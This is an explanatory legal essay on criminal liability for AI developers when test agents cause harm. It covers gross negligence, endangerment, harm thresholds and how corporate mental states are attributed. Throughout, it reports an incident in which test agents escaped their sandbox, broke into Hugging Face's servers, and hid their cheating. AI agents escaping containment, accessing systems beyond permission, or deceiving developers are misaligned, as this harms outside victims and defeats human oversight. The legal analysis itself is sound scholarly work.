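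Legislators and regulators can also change the incentives. They can punish gross negligence, which requires no awareness of the risk, make testing and reporting compulsory so that companies cannot choose to remain ignorant, or reward disclosure. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them, and it generally does not recommend prosecuting them. California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A developer that finds a similar incident in its records may therefore have no legal duty to disclose it, and good reason to worry about how a prosecutor would use the disclosure.

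## Gross negligence: why carelessness without serious harm is rarely a crime

English and American law mostly punish gross negligence only when someone has died or been injured, so prosecutors can seldom use the charge against a developer that never checked what its agents could do. It would otherwise seem to fit, because prosecutors could argue that the developer should have seen a risk without proving that it did. English judges have also made it hard to convict anyone for failing to make a check.

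### How bad the carelessness must be

Gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence only in degree, and courts have struggled to say how large the difference must be.

*State v. Williams* (1971) shows what happens when ordinary negligence is enough for a manslaughter conviction. A couple in Washington state thought their baby had toothache and did not take him to a doctor, partly because they feared that welfare officers would take him away. He died of complications from an abscessed tooth. An appeal court upheld the couple's convictions, although the judges accepted that they loved the child. Washington's legislature later raised the requirement to criminal negligence, the usual American minimum for homicide.

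The English threshold is higher still. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the guidance English prosecutors follow, quotes a direction to jurors that even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough". The conduct must have been truly exceptionally bad. In *R v Sellu* (2016), the Court of Appeal quashed a surgeon's conviction partly because the trial judge had not explained to the jury how bad the conduct had to be.

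### What English prosecutors must prove

The leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), arose from an eye operation. The tube carrying oxygen to the patient came loose, and the anaesthetist, John Adomako, did not notice for several minutes. The patient's heart stopped and he later died. One expert said a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld Adomako's conviction and set out a test that judges have since divided into five elements. The ambulance example shows how each element would apply if a team never thought about outside systems, its agents disabled the dispatch system, and a patient died.

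**A duty of care.** People owe no general duty to rescue strangers, but they can owe a duty not to endanger them. According to the CPS, a judge facing a new situation asks whether the damage was foreseeable, whether the victim was close enough to the defendant in the legal sense, and whether imposing a duty would be fair. The team would argue that it had never dealt with the ambulance service or its patients. Prosecutors could cite *R v Evans* (2009), in which a woman gave her half-sister heroin and did not call for help when the half-sister fell ill. Under *Evans*, someone who helps create a situation that he knows, or ought to know, has become life-threatening must normally take reasonable steps to save the victim. On that basis, the team would have had a duty to act at least from the time it should have realised that the dispatch system was down.

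The defendant must have **breached that duty** by falling below the standard of a competent person doing the same job. A beginner's inexperience is no excuse at this stage, though a jury may consider it when deciding whether the breach was gross. If a responsible body of professionals would have done what the defendant did, he was not negligent. This rule helps AI developers whose rivals contain their agents in similar ways.

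**A serious and obvious risk of death.** A reasonably prudent person in the defendant's position must have been able to foresee it. A risk of serious injury is not enough. In *R v Broughton* (2020), as Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins Dixon MPM North West Ltd* (2021) explains, the Court of Appeal said that "serious" means much more than minimal or remote. (*Broughton* lists six elements because it divides this one in two.)

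**Causation.** The breach need not be the main cause of death, but it must be more than a trivial one. In *Broughton*, the prosecution failed to prove this against a man who gave his girlfriend a drug at a music festival and did not get her medical help in time. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%, and the court quashed the conviction because that left a real possibility that she would have died anyway.

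A jury decides whether a breach was gross by considering all the circumstances and asking whether it was bad enough to be criminal. Critics call this test circular, because jurors must convict if they think the conduct was a crime. The Court of Appeal rejected that complaint in *R v Misra* (2004). The CPS guidance gives more concrete signs of a serious breach, such as ignoring colleagues' warnings or overriding a system known to be safe.

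The offence also requires each defendant's conduct to be gross on its own, which matters in any large organisation because prosecutors cannot add several people's failings together. If one engineer misconfigured the network, another forgot to switch on the monitoring and a third misread an alert, and each made an ordinary mistake, none of them is guilty even if the combination was appalling.

### Rose and the check that was never made

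In February 2012, a mother took her seven-year-old son, Vincent Barker, to an optician in Ipswich for a routine eye test. An assistant photographed the backs of his eyes, and the optometrist, Honey Rose, recorded no concerns. The photographs showed a swollen optic nerve, which would have led any competent optometrist to send him to hospital urgently. Five months later, Vincent died from a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated (*Honey Maria Rose v R*, Court of Appeal, 2017).

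The law required Rose to examine the backs of Vincent's eyes, and the prosecution said she had failed to do so properly, without good reason. A jury convicted her of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what a competent optometrist would have known at the time of the breach, without the examination. The judges said that an obvious risk is "clear and unambiguous" and does not depend on further investigation. Vincent had come for a routine check, and the few headaches he had over Christmas had stopped. According to the Law Gazette, a prudent optometrist would have known at most that skipping the examination might mean missing a sign of disease.

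The court was worried about how upholding the conviction would affect other professionals. A doctor who left out a routine blood test could then be guilty of manslaughter whenever the test would have revealed a fatal illness, however unlikely that had seemed. The judges did not excuse Rose's conduct but left it to her regulator. The regulator later suspended her, according to CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal*.

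It is still uncomfortable that an optometrist who looked at the photographs and ignored the swelling could be guilty of manslaughter, while one who never looked could not, even though the photographs were on the shop's own computer. Mullock (2018) calls this problem "negligent ignorance" in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*. The earlier objection to recklessness, that it favours companies that do not look for risks, applies to gross negligence too.

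A year later, the Court of Appeal set a limit on *Rose* in *Winterton v R* (2018). Andrew Winterton managed a building site where a contractor had dug a drainage trench two metres deep, with vertical, unsupported sides in loose soil. It collapsed and killed a labourer. Winterton claimed that he had never seen the trench in a dangerous state and relied on *Rose*. But he had visited the site every day, and the trench was bound to collapse at some point. He could have seen the danger just by looking at the trench, without carrying out an inspection. The court upheld his conviction and four-year sentence.

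### A company that skips a safety evaluation

*Rose* applies beyond medicine. Soon after the judgment, the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) pointed out that the law is the same for deaths in health and safety cases.

Suppose a developer's rules require a two-day check on whether a new model's agents can leave the test network, and a manager skips it to save time. The check would have shown that the agents could reach a hospital's systems. They do reach them, and a patient dies. If nothing else had suggested a danger to life, the manager would probably escape conviction under *Rose*, however easy the check would have been. If an earlier model had already entered a hospital's systems through the same hole, he would be in Winterton's position.

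A prosecutor might try to avoid *Rose* by describing the breach differently. Rose did not cause Vincent's illness, whereas the developer created the danger, so the prosecutor could argue that the manager's breach was starting the test rather than skipping the check. This is a better argument because the jury would then consider what a competent person would have expected from releasing hacking agents on a badly sealed network. But the jury would still have to judge that by what was known on the day.

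OpenAI had more warning than Rose did. According to Axios, an internal team saw agents using the improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity and decided the test did not need to stop. If somebody had died in July, prosecutors would have argued that these signs were as visible as the trench. The defence would have replied that they pointed to cheating and perhaps hacking, and *Rose* holds that a recognisable risk of something serious is not a recognisable risk of death.

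An American court need not follow *Rose*. Under the Model Penal Code's definition, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and missing it must be a gross deviation from reasonable care, but the risk need not be obvious. A jury might well find that somebody who skipped a compulsory check had missed such a risk. The definition also refers to the circumstances known to the defendant, however, so a defence lawyer could make an argument similar to the one in *Rose*.

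### Why a near miss is usually no offence

If the patient survives, the case against the careless team largely disappears, for three reasons that build on one another.

Most offences of negligence require a death or an injury. The Model Penal Code punishes negligent homicide, but it punishes negligent injury only if the defendant used a deadly weapon. English law has no general offence of injuring someone through carelessness, although it has several for drivers. German law is stricter and makes any negligent bodily injury a crime.

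Attempt, the charge the law usually uses when someone fails to cause harm, generally requires intent. In *Thacker v. Commonwealth* (1922), a man in Virginia shot at a lamp in a roadside tent and narrowly missed a woman lying in bed with her baby. The state's highest court overturned his conviction for attempted murder because he had been aiming at the lamp, although he could have faced a murder charge if he had killed her. In England, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 similarly requires an intent to commit the full offence. Colorado is unusual in allowing a charge of attempted reckless manslaughter, but even its supreme court rejected attempted negligent homicide, because nobody can intend a killing that is by definition unintended.

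A near miss caused by gross negligence is usually not a crime, because there is neither a completed offence nor an attempt. Legislatures have made exceptions for familiar dangers. In Britain, for example, careless driving is an offence even if the driver hits nothing. Neither country has an equivalent offence of careless computing.

### Three versions of the same break-in

To see how much depends on the outcome, suppose that a company's test goes wrong exactly as OpenAI's did, through the same decisions by the same people, but ends in one of three ways. In the first, the agents read some files at Hugging Face and leave. In the second, they wipe data that Hugging Face's customers cannot recover, causing $500 million of losses. In the third, they go on to a hospital, and a patient dies after the records system fails. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) quotes security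 experts who thought the agents could have reached a hospital. The table assumes that nobody at the company intended or knew of any break-in.

| Outcome | If the staff were grossly negligent | If they were reckless |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | No general offence | No general offence, unless they endangered someone's life or safety |
| $500 million of lost data | Usually no offence | Usually no offence, because laws on reckless damage mostly protect physical property |
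| A patient's death | Negligent homicide under the Code; gross negligence manslaughter in England if the risk of death was obvious | Manslaughter |

The second row is the most surprising. In England, recklessly breaking a £200 window is criminal damage, but the Criminal Damage Act 1971 expressly excludes changes to a computer's contents unless they impair its physical condition. The Code's offence of criminal mischief covers only damage to tangible property. It includes negligent damage if the defendant used fire, explosives or something similarly dangerous, so someone who carelessly burned down a warehouse of paper records could be guilty of it, but not someone who carelessly erased the same records from a computer. The hacking statutes protect data, but they require intent or knowledge about the access, so the data's owners would have to rely on civil claims.

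Even in the third version, a conviction is far from certain, because the prosecution must prove that the failure caused the death. In September 2020, ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf. A 78-year-old woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but dropped that part of the case two months later because they concluded she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

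### Harm thresholds in statutes

Some laws require a stated amount of harm before they apply, or before a heavier penalty does. Under the CFAA, reckless damage carries up to five years only if the offence caused at least one of six harms:

- losses of $5,000 or more within a year;
- actual or potential interference with someone's medical care;
- physical injury;
- a threat to public health or safety;
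- damage to a US government computer used for justice, defence or national security;
- damage to ten or more computers within a year.

Otherwise the maximum sentence is one year. The $5,000 threshold is easy to meet because the act counts the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, and a week of specialist work can cost more than that. Hugging Face's costs almost certainly did. Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, though prosecutors would have to show that this damaged at least ten of them to meet the last threshold. OpenAI is outside the act because the act requires intentional access, however large the loss.

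Victims can sue under the CFAA only if the violation involved one of the first five harms. In 2001 Congress added a sentence barring any action under that provision for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. A customer therefore cannot use the CFAA to sue a software company over a bug that crashes a computer. The bar would probably also stop a claim that a developer had designed its model badly, although carelessly running a test is arguably not design. The bar does not affect state law, and Liu reported that Ohm told the Senate hearing that negligence and product liability claims might still be available.

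Ohm also wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability, but even that proposal had a harm threshold. Liu describes it as covering physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, mentions only serious physical injury and death. The loss of some private datasets would not ordinarily qualify under either description.

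Harm thresholds are harder to defend in laws that only require companies to report incidents. According to KQED, California's law on the most advanced models requires a developer to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but only if the incident killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. The statute also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED concluded that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test, but that is debatable because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not the agents' attempts to hide their cheating.

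The European Union's AI Act uses a similar list. An incident is "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that only the last of these plausibly applied to the Hugging Face intrusion.

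Regulators in older industries require companies to report more. British employers must report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody was nearby. The purpose is to learn about a fault before it kills someone, so the duty to report can't depend on an injury.

### Offences of creating a danger

The main American exception to the requirement of harm is reckless endangerment. Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanour if he recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". In the ambulance example, the manager who read the warning and ran the test anyway could be guilty even if a neighbour drove the patient to hospital in time. The team that never thought about the danger could not be guilty, because the offence requires recklessness.

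Section 211.2 protects people rather than data, so it would not apply to the Hugging Face break-in unless somebody's life or safety was put at risk, and no account suggests that it was. Not every state has this offence. California, where OpenAI is based, punishes particular kinds of dangerous conduct, such as reckless driving, but has no general offence of reckless endangerment.

Section 220.2 of the Code, a less familiar provision, might cover more conduct. It makes it a misdemeanour to risk a catastrophe recklessly by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means, including any other way of causing "potentially widespread injury or damage". Pennsylvania has a version of this offence, and a prosecutor there could argue that an agent capable of disabling hundreds of companies at once is one of those means. The defence would say that the drafters were thinking of floods and poison gas, and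 a judge might agree if they thought people should have fair warning before a criminal statute is extended.

Britain has a broader offence that requires neither harm nor a guilty mind. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses, as far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to health or safety risks. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling tower. The museum argued that nobody had shown that the bacteria had escaped into the street. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because a possibility of danger was enough. Once the prosecution proves that a risk existed, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it.

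A company that let hacking agents into a British hospital's systems could therefore be guilty under section 3 even if no patient was harmed. The fine has no upper limit, and judges setting it consider the harm the company risked as well as any it caused. The company could not rely on *Rose*, because the offence does not require the risk to be obvious or to be a risk of death. But the section concerns health and safety, so it would still not cover the first two versions of the break-in.

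Prosecutors often charge health and safety offences alongside manslaughter, as an alternative more likely to lead to a conviction. In *Winterton*, the jury acquitted the contractor who dug the trench of manslaughter but convicted him of health and safety offences, for which he received 12 months in prison. The court fined the building company £55,000.

### The Corporate Manslaughter Act

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies gross negligence to organisations themselves. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The way senior managers ran or organised those activities must be a substantial element of the breach. The duties covered include those arising from supplying goods or services and from other commercial activities, which could include running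 AI agents.

The act removes two of the obstacles that protect individuals. First, jurors can look at the organisation's management as a whole, so the three engineers' separate mistakes could count together as evidence of a badly run system. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged the failure. Second, the act does not list an obvious risk of death as an element of the offence. The jury must consider how much of a risk of death the failure posed, but only if the company also broke health and safety law. *Rose* might therefore help a company that had skipped a safety evaluation less than it would help the company's manager, though defence lawyers would still try to rely on it.

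The act still requires a death, and the fatal injury must generally have happened in the United Kingdom. A company that nearly killed a ward full of patients could not be guilty of corporate manslaughter, and there is no offence of attempting it.

### Should guilt depend on luck?

In the three versions of the break-in, the staff made the same decisions with the same information. Whether they killed anyone depended on which server the agents happened to find. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Thomas Nagel, who with Bernard Williams gave it its modern form in the 1970s, gave the example of a lorry driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death. He would have been just as negligent had no child appeared, but he would have much less to answer for.

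The argument against letting luck decide starts from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they control. The driver controls when he has his brakes checked, but not where children run. Adam Smith made a similar point in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), using the example of a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a street without looking. Smith thought a careful system of policing would punish the man even if the stone hit nobody, but observed that people would be shocked to see him punished severely for a harmless throw.

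That reaction may be partly an illusion. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people blamed an unlucky agent more than a lucky one when they read about only one of them, but that most blamed both equally when they compared the two cases. Jurors in a homicide trial likewise judge only one case, that of an unlucky agent.

Defenders of the present law reply that a death makes a real difference, because the victim's family has a claim to hear a court say who was responsible. No one has such a claim when nobody is hurt. Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher, argued in 1988 that people who act are in effect betting on how things turn out, and that since they take the credit when they are lucky, they cannot fairly refuse the blame when they are not. The argument applies well to companies, since a developer that would have kept the profits from a successful test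 has little reason to complain when it has to answer for a disastrous one.

David Lewis offered a more ingenious defence in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). If the state held a lottery that gave every offender who ran the same risk the same chance of a heavy sentence, the system might be odd, but it would treat them equally. Punishing only those whose risks end in harm works in much the same way, with the harm serving as the draw. Lewis was unsure whether such a lottery was just, but he thought it less obviously unjust than it looks.

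In theory, the lottery can deter carelessness. If a careless test has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, a $1 billion fine after a death costs the company as much on average as a $1 million fine for every careless test. But a company worth $200 million can pay at most a fifth of the $1 billion fine, which weakens the deterrent. The lottery also punishes nobody until the harm has happened, which is a poor arrangement if the harm could be very large. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" at the September hearing and said that people might not be so lucky next time.

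A more practical defence is that requiring harm limits the power of the state. Almost everyone is grossly careless at some point, so if gross carelessness alone were a crime, prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge from among millions of people. Harm also helps to prove that the risk was real. Without it, a jury must rely on experts' estimates of what might have happened.

These arguments justify a heavier sentence when someone dies better than they justify having no offence when nobody does. Many legal systems already treat intentional crimes this way, punishing attempted murder less severely than murder, but none ignores it. The argument from proof is also weaker for AI tests than for most carelessness. A driver who drifts across an empty road while looking at his phone leaves no evidence, but OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages and a record of the servers they entered.

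## Whose state of mind counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so a court can find it reckless only by treating a person's state of mind as the company's. In US federal courts that person can be any employee, while English judges long required someone close to the board. In June 2026, OpenAI staff looked into the alarm about the company's agents and let the test go on. Under the federal rule, whatever those employees understood about the danger would count as OpenAI's understanding, but in England it probably would not.

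To compare the rules, suppose that an engineer at an AI company receives a warning that a test network has an open route to the internet. She files a report and does nothing further, unaware that anyone plans to use the network. A manager on another team, who has not seen the report, approves a test of hacking agents on that network. The agents get out onto the internet and disable an ambulance service's dispatch system. Suppose also that causing such a failure recklessly is a crime. Anyone who knew about both the open route and the planned test would have seen the risk, but no one at the company knew about both.

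### Any employee: the federal rule

Federal courts use *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a rule they borrowed from civil law. Under this rule, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central R. R. v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, but its traffic managers secretly refunded five cents to keep a customer from sending the sugar by water. Federal law prohibited such rebates, and the trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000. The company argued that this punished innocent shareholders for something neither they nor the board had authorised. The Court rejected this argument because the railroad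 had profited from the rebates and could act only through its agents, so their knowledge and purposes could fairly count as its own. It added that prosecuting only individuals had failed to stop the practice.

Under the rule, a company can be convicted even if it tried to obey the law. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. This broke competition law and company policy, and his superiors had told him not to do it. The Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction anyway. Prosecutors can decide not to charge a company because of its precautions, and a judge can reduce its fine, but the precautions are not a defence.

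In the ambulance example, however, the rule would not help the prosecution, because neither the engineer nor the manager was aware of the risk. The court would have no reckless employee whose state of mind it could attribute to the company. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, notes in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) that a large company can divide its work so that every employee is innocent even though their combined actions amount to misconduct.

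### High managerial agents: the Model Penal Code

Section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code is narrower than the federal rule for most serious crimes. A company is liable only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. The Code defines a high managerial agent as an officer, or any other agent whose duties carry enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. The Code's rule is closer to the federal one for minor offences and for regulatory statutes that are clearly meant to apply to companies.

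States that adopted the idea differ on which employees it covers. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes follow the Code's wording closely. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 20.20* also covers managers whose authority to supervise other employees is comparable to an officer's. A prosecutor in New York could therefore argue that the head of a testing team was senior enough, even if she had no say in company policy.

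The rule protects a company like Hilton from one disobedient employee, but it may also protect a company whose leaders deliberately avoid learning what their staff are doing. For this reason the highest court in Massachusetts refused to adopt it in *Commonwealth v. Beneficial Finance* (1971), in which lending companies had bribed state officials. The court reasoned that boards do not usually vote to commit crimes, so it asked instead whether the company had given the employee enough authority to act for it in the business he was handling.

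The ambulance prosecution would also fail under the Code, even if the manager who approved the test were senior enough, because she did not know that the network was open. Prosecutors would need evidence that somebody higher up had recklessly tolerated the danger, for example by reading a series of similar reports and doing nothing.

### Collective knowledge

Some American courts have tried to solve the problem of divided knowledge by adding together what different employees know. The main authority is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank did not report the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena.

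The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The bank argued on appeal that the instruction let jurors convict it for poor internal communications. The appeal court rejected this, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into small pieces and should not escape liability by doing so.

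The case is weaker support for the doctrine than it first appears. One teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had deliberately left one unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". With that evidence, the prosecution hardly needed to combine what different employees knew. A commentary published by Mondaq (2010) therefore calls the court's remarks on collective knowledge *dicta*, meaning that the result did not depend on them. The commentary concerned another case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what separate employees innocently knew to prove that the company had knowingly made a false claim.

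Even if courts accept collective knowledge, they cannot easily accept collective intent. If one clerk knows that a customer withdrew $6,000 and another knows that he withdrew $7,000 an hour later, it makes some sense to say that the bank knows he withdrew $13,000. But if one engineer intends to open a network port and another intends to test some agents, their combined intentions do not amount to an intention to break into Hugging Face. The trial judge in *Bank of New England* did not combine intentions either. To show that the bank had acted wilfully, the prosecution had to prove that a particular employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

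Tobacco companies raised the issue after the government won a civil racketeering case against them. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court whether a company could have a specific intent to defraud without evidence that any individual in it had that intent. The Court declined to hear the case.

Recklessness requires both knowing of a risk and choosing to run it. Under collective knowledge, the company in the ambulance example would be treated as knowing both that the network was open and that hacking agents would run on it. But nobody concluded that an outside system was in danger or decided to run that risk. If the company had ignored dozens of similar reports, a prosecutor would do better to argue organisational indifference. That would extend the idea well beyond *Bank of New England*, where the court was interpreting "willfully" in a banking statute.

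Companies' use of AI may make divided knowledge a less convincing excuse. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes ways to measure what a company knows when it uses AI to store and retrieve information, so that courts could examine the results. If the company in the example had an assistant that could search both the engineer's report and the test schedule, the manager could have discovered the danger with one question. Her failure to ask would then look more careless, but it would not show that she was aware of the risk.

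### England: from the directing mind to the senior manager

English law traditionally looked for a person who was the company's "directing mind and will". *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1915 House of Lords decision. This approach is called the identification rule because the court identifies that person with the company.

In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price and ran out of the reduced packets. An assistant put out full-price ones, the shop's manager failed to notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager was another person. He ran one of several hundred shops and followed instructions from above, so his failings were not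 Tesco's own.

This rule favours large companies. The owner of a corner shop is probably its directing mind, so his dishonesty makes the shop guilty, while a multinational's decisions may pass through many people, none of them senior enough to count. In 2018 the High Court refused to reinstate fraud charges against Barclays over how it had raised money during the financial crisis. Even the chief executive did not count as the bank's directing mind for those deals, because the board had kept the power to make the final decision.

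Parliament responded with section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which came into force that December. The section makes a company guilty if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The head of research at an AI company would almost certainly qualify, and the head of safety testing might.

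The 2023 list covers offences such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, but not hacking. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed to extend the rule to every offence. By August 2026 Slabe was describing the senior-manager test as the general English position. The older rule would still apply to anything a company did before the change took effect.

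The wider rule requires a senior manager to have personally committed the offence, including its mental element, so it does not help prosecutors when knowledge is divided among several people. The Corporate Manslaughter Act lets jurors consider a company's management as a whole, but only if someone has died.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows prosecutors to prove a company's fault from how it behaves as well as from its managers' states of mind. A company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* lists ways of proving this, including showing that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring people to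 obey the law. The Code defines culture to include attitudes, policies and practices in the part of the company where the offence happened.

In the ambulance example, evidence that managers regularly approved tests without reading security reports, and that everybody knew it, might be enough. But prosecutors have hardly used these provisions since they took effect, and culture is difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt. When a company produces its written policies, the prosecution will need employees willing to testify that nobody followed them. Section 12.4 is simpler for offences of negligence, since it lets the court add together the conduct of any number of employees and decide whether the company as a whole was negligent.

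Canada changed its law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992. Section 22.1 of its Criminal Code, in force since 2004, sets two conditions for convicting a company of an offence of negligence. First, the conduct of its employees must amount to the offence, and the court can combine what several employees did or failed to do as if one person had done it all. Second, the senior officer responsible for that part of the business, or the senior officers together, must have departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

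Section 22.1 fits the ambulance example best. If one person had read the warning and then approved the test, that person could well be criminally negligent, so the first part is probably met. For the second part, the prosecution would argue that the head of testing should have made sure security warnings reached the people who approved tests. This part protects a company that had a good system and suffered a freak failure. Canada's offence of criminal negligence also requires a death or an injury, so the company would not be guilty of it if every patient reached hospital in time.

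For offences that require recklessness or intent, section 22.2 applies instead, and a senior officer must have that mental state. A senior officer can work outside headquarters. In *R v Metron Construction* (2013), which followed the collapse of a suspended platform in Toronto that killed four workers, the senior officer was a site supervisor.

If one person knows both facts and starts the test anyway, the outcome depends mainly on how senior that person is. The table covers only cases where the person acted for the company's benefit.

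| Rule | A team manager knew both facts | The head of research knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule | Guilty | Guilty |
| Model Penal Code | Guilty only if the manager's conduct represents company policy | Guilty |
| English identification rule | Not guilty | Guilty only if the board had handed over full control of testing |
| English senior-manager rule | Probably not guilty | Guilty, if the rule covers the offence |
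| Australia | Guilty if, for example, the company's culture tolerated such risks | Guilty, unless the company proves it exercised due diligence |
| Canada, section 22.2 | Guilty if testing is an important part of the business | Guilty |

### Can an AI agent be the company's agent?

All these rules attribute the conduct or mental state of human beings to the company. Engineers call a system like the one that entered Hugging Face an "agent", but in law an agent is a person or organisation that acts on someone else's behalf. Petrin notes that only humans and legal entities can be agents under existing law, which treats a computer program as an instrument its user acts through.

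If the agents at Hugging Face counted as employees, a court could apply *respondeat superior* and attribute their conduct, and perhaps their written plans, to OpenAI. Petrin doubts that civil courts often need this step, because lawyers can usually trace the harm to a failure in how a company designed, tested or supervised its system. He sees two narrow gaps. The first is unforeseeable harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. The second is an offence that requires an intention or knowledge that no human had. The second gap is much wider in criminal law, where it includes the CFAA offences that might otherwise apply to the break-ins.

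In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, a survey of the debate, Sachoulidou (2024) argues that criminal conduct requires free will and a capacity for reflection, which AI systems lack. She also argues that when harm was unpredictable, it may be better to accept a gap in liability than to convict a human who could not have prevented it. Companies also lack free will, but many countries convict them anyway.

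### Diamantis's argument

Diamantis has made the most developed case for attributing an AI system's conduct to a company. He does not claim that software is a person. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* he argues roughly as follows:

1. The law treats employees' acts as the company's for two reasons. The company controls its employees, so holding it liable prevents harm, and it benefits from their work, so holding it liable is fair.
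2. Neither reason depends on the employee being human.
3. Companies control and benefit from many of their algorithms in the same way.
4. When a company has both substantial control of an algorithm and a substantial claim to its benefits, the algorithm's conduct should therefore count as the company's conduct.

He requires both control and benefit because either alone would cover too much. If control were enough, a social media company would be responsible whenever a user misused its platform, and a business that relied on somebody else's search engine would be responsible for harm the search engine caused if benefit were enough.

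Signs that a company controls a system include the power to design, monitor, modify, override and shut it down. Diamantis applies this to the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving test car hit in Arizona. Uber had all of these powers, so in his view Uber itself drove into her. Whether that was a crime would still depend on the company's mental state.

OpenAI would probably meet both conditions for the July break-in. It built the models, ran the agents and could have stopped them. It might reply that it had lost control, which is true in the ordinary sense, but an employer is not excused when a delivery driver stops answering the phone either. OpenAI could also say that it gained nothing when the agents cheated on its own test, but Diamantis's condition is that the company takes the benefits of the system, not that it benefits from each act.

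The break-ins involving Irregular are harder cases, because Anthropic built Claude but Irregular helped to run the tests. Diamantis accepts that several companies may share control of one system and that his test is less predictable than a fixed rule. He thinks the flexibility justifies the loss of predictability, since companies would find ways around a more precise rule. His argument is more persuasive for civil claims than for prosecutions, because people are entitled to know in advance what the criminal law forbids.

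He hopes judges will adopt the idea without waiting for legislators, because judges largely created the existing rule for companies. But the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that rule in *New York Central* while applying a statute that expressly made the acts of a railroad's agents the railroad's own. No statute does the same for AI systems, and federal judges are wary of extending criminal liability on their own.

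The argument also doesn't supply a theory of corporate intent, which is the harder half of the problem. A prosecutor in a hacking case needs one, but she may not need a new theory of corporate conduct, because *Morris* already suggests that a program's entry into a computer can be its author's access.

### Inferring intent from a pattern

In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis proposes that a company using an algorithm to do an employee's job should be treated in law as having the same mental state as one whose employees behaved the same way. Suppose a bank's loan officers reject qualified black applicants for years and continue after the bank sees figures showing the pattern. A jury could infer that the bank meant to discriminate. If software made the same decisions and the bank kept using it after seeing the same figures, the jury could draw the same inference without deciding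 whether the software had a mind.

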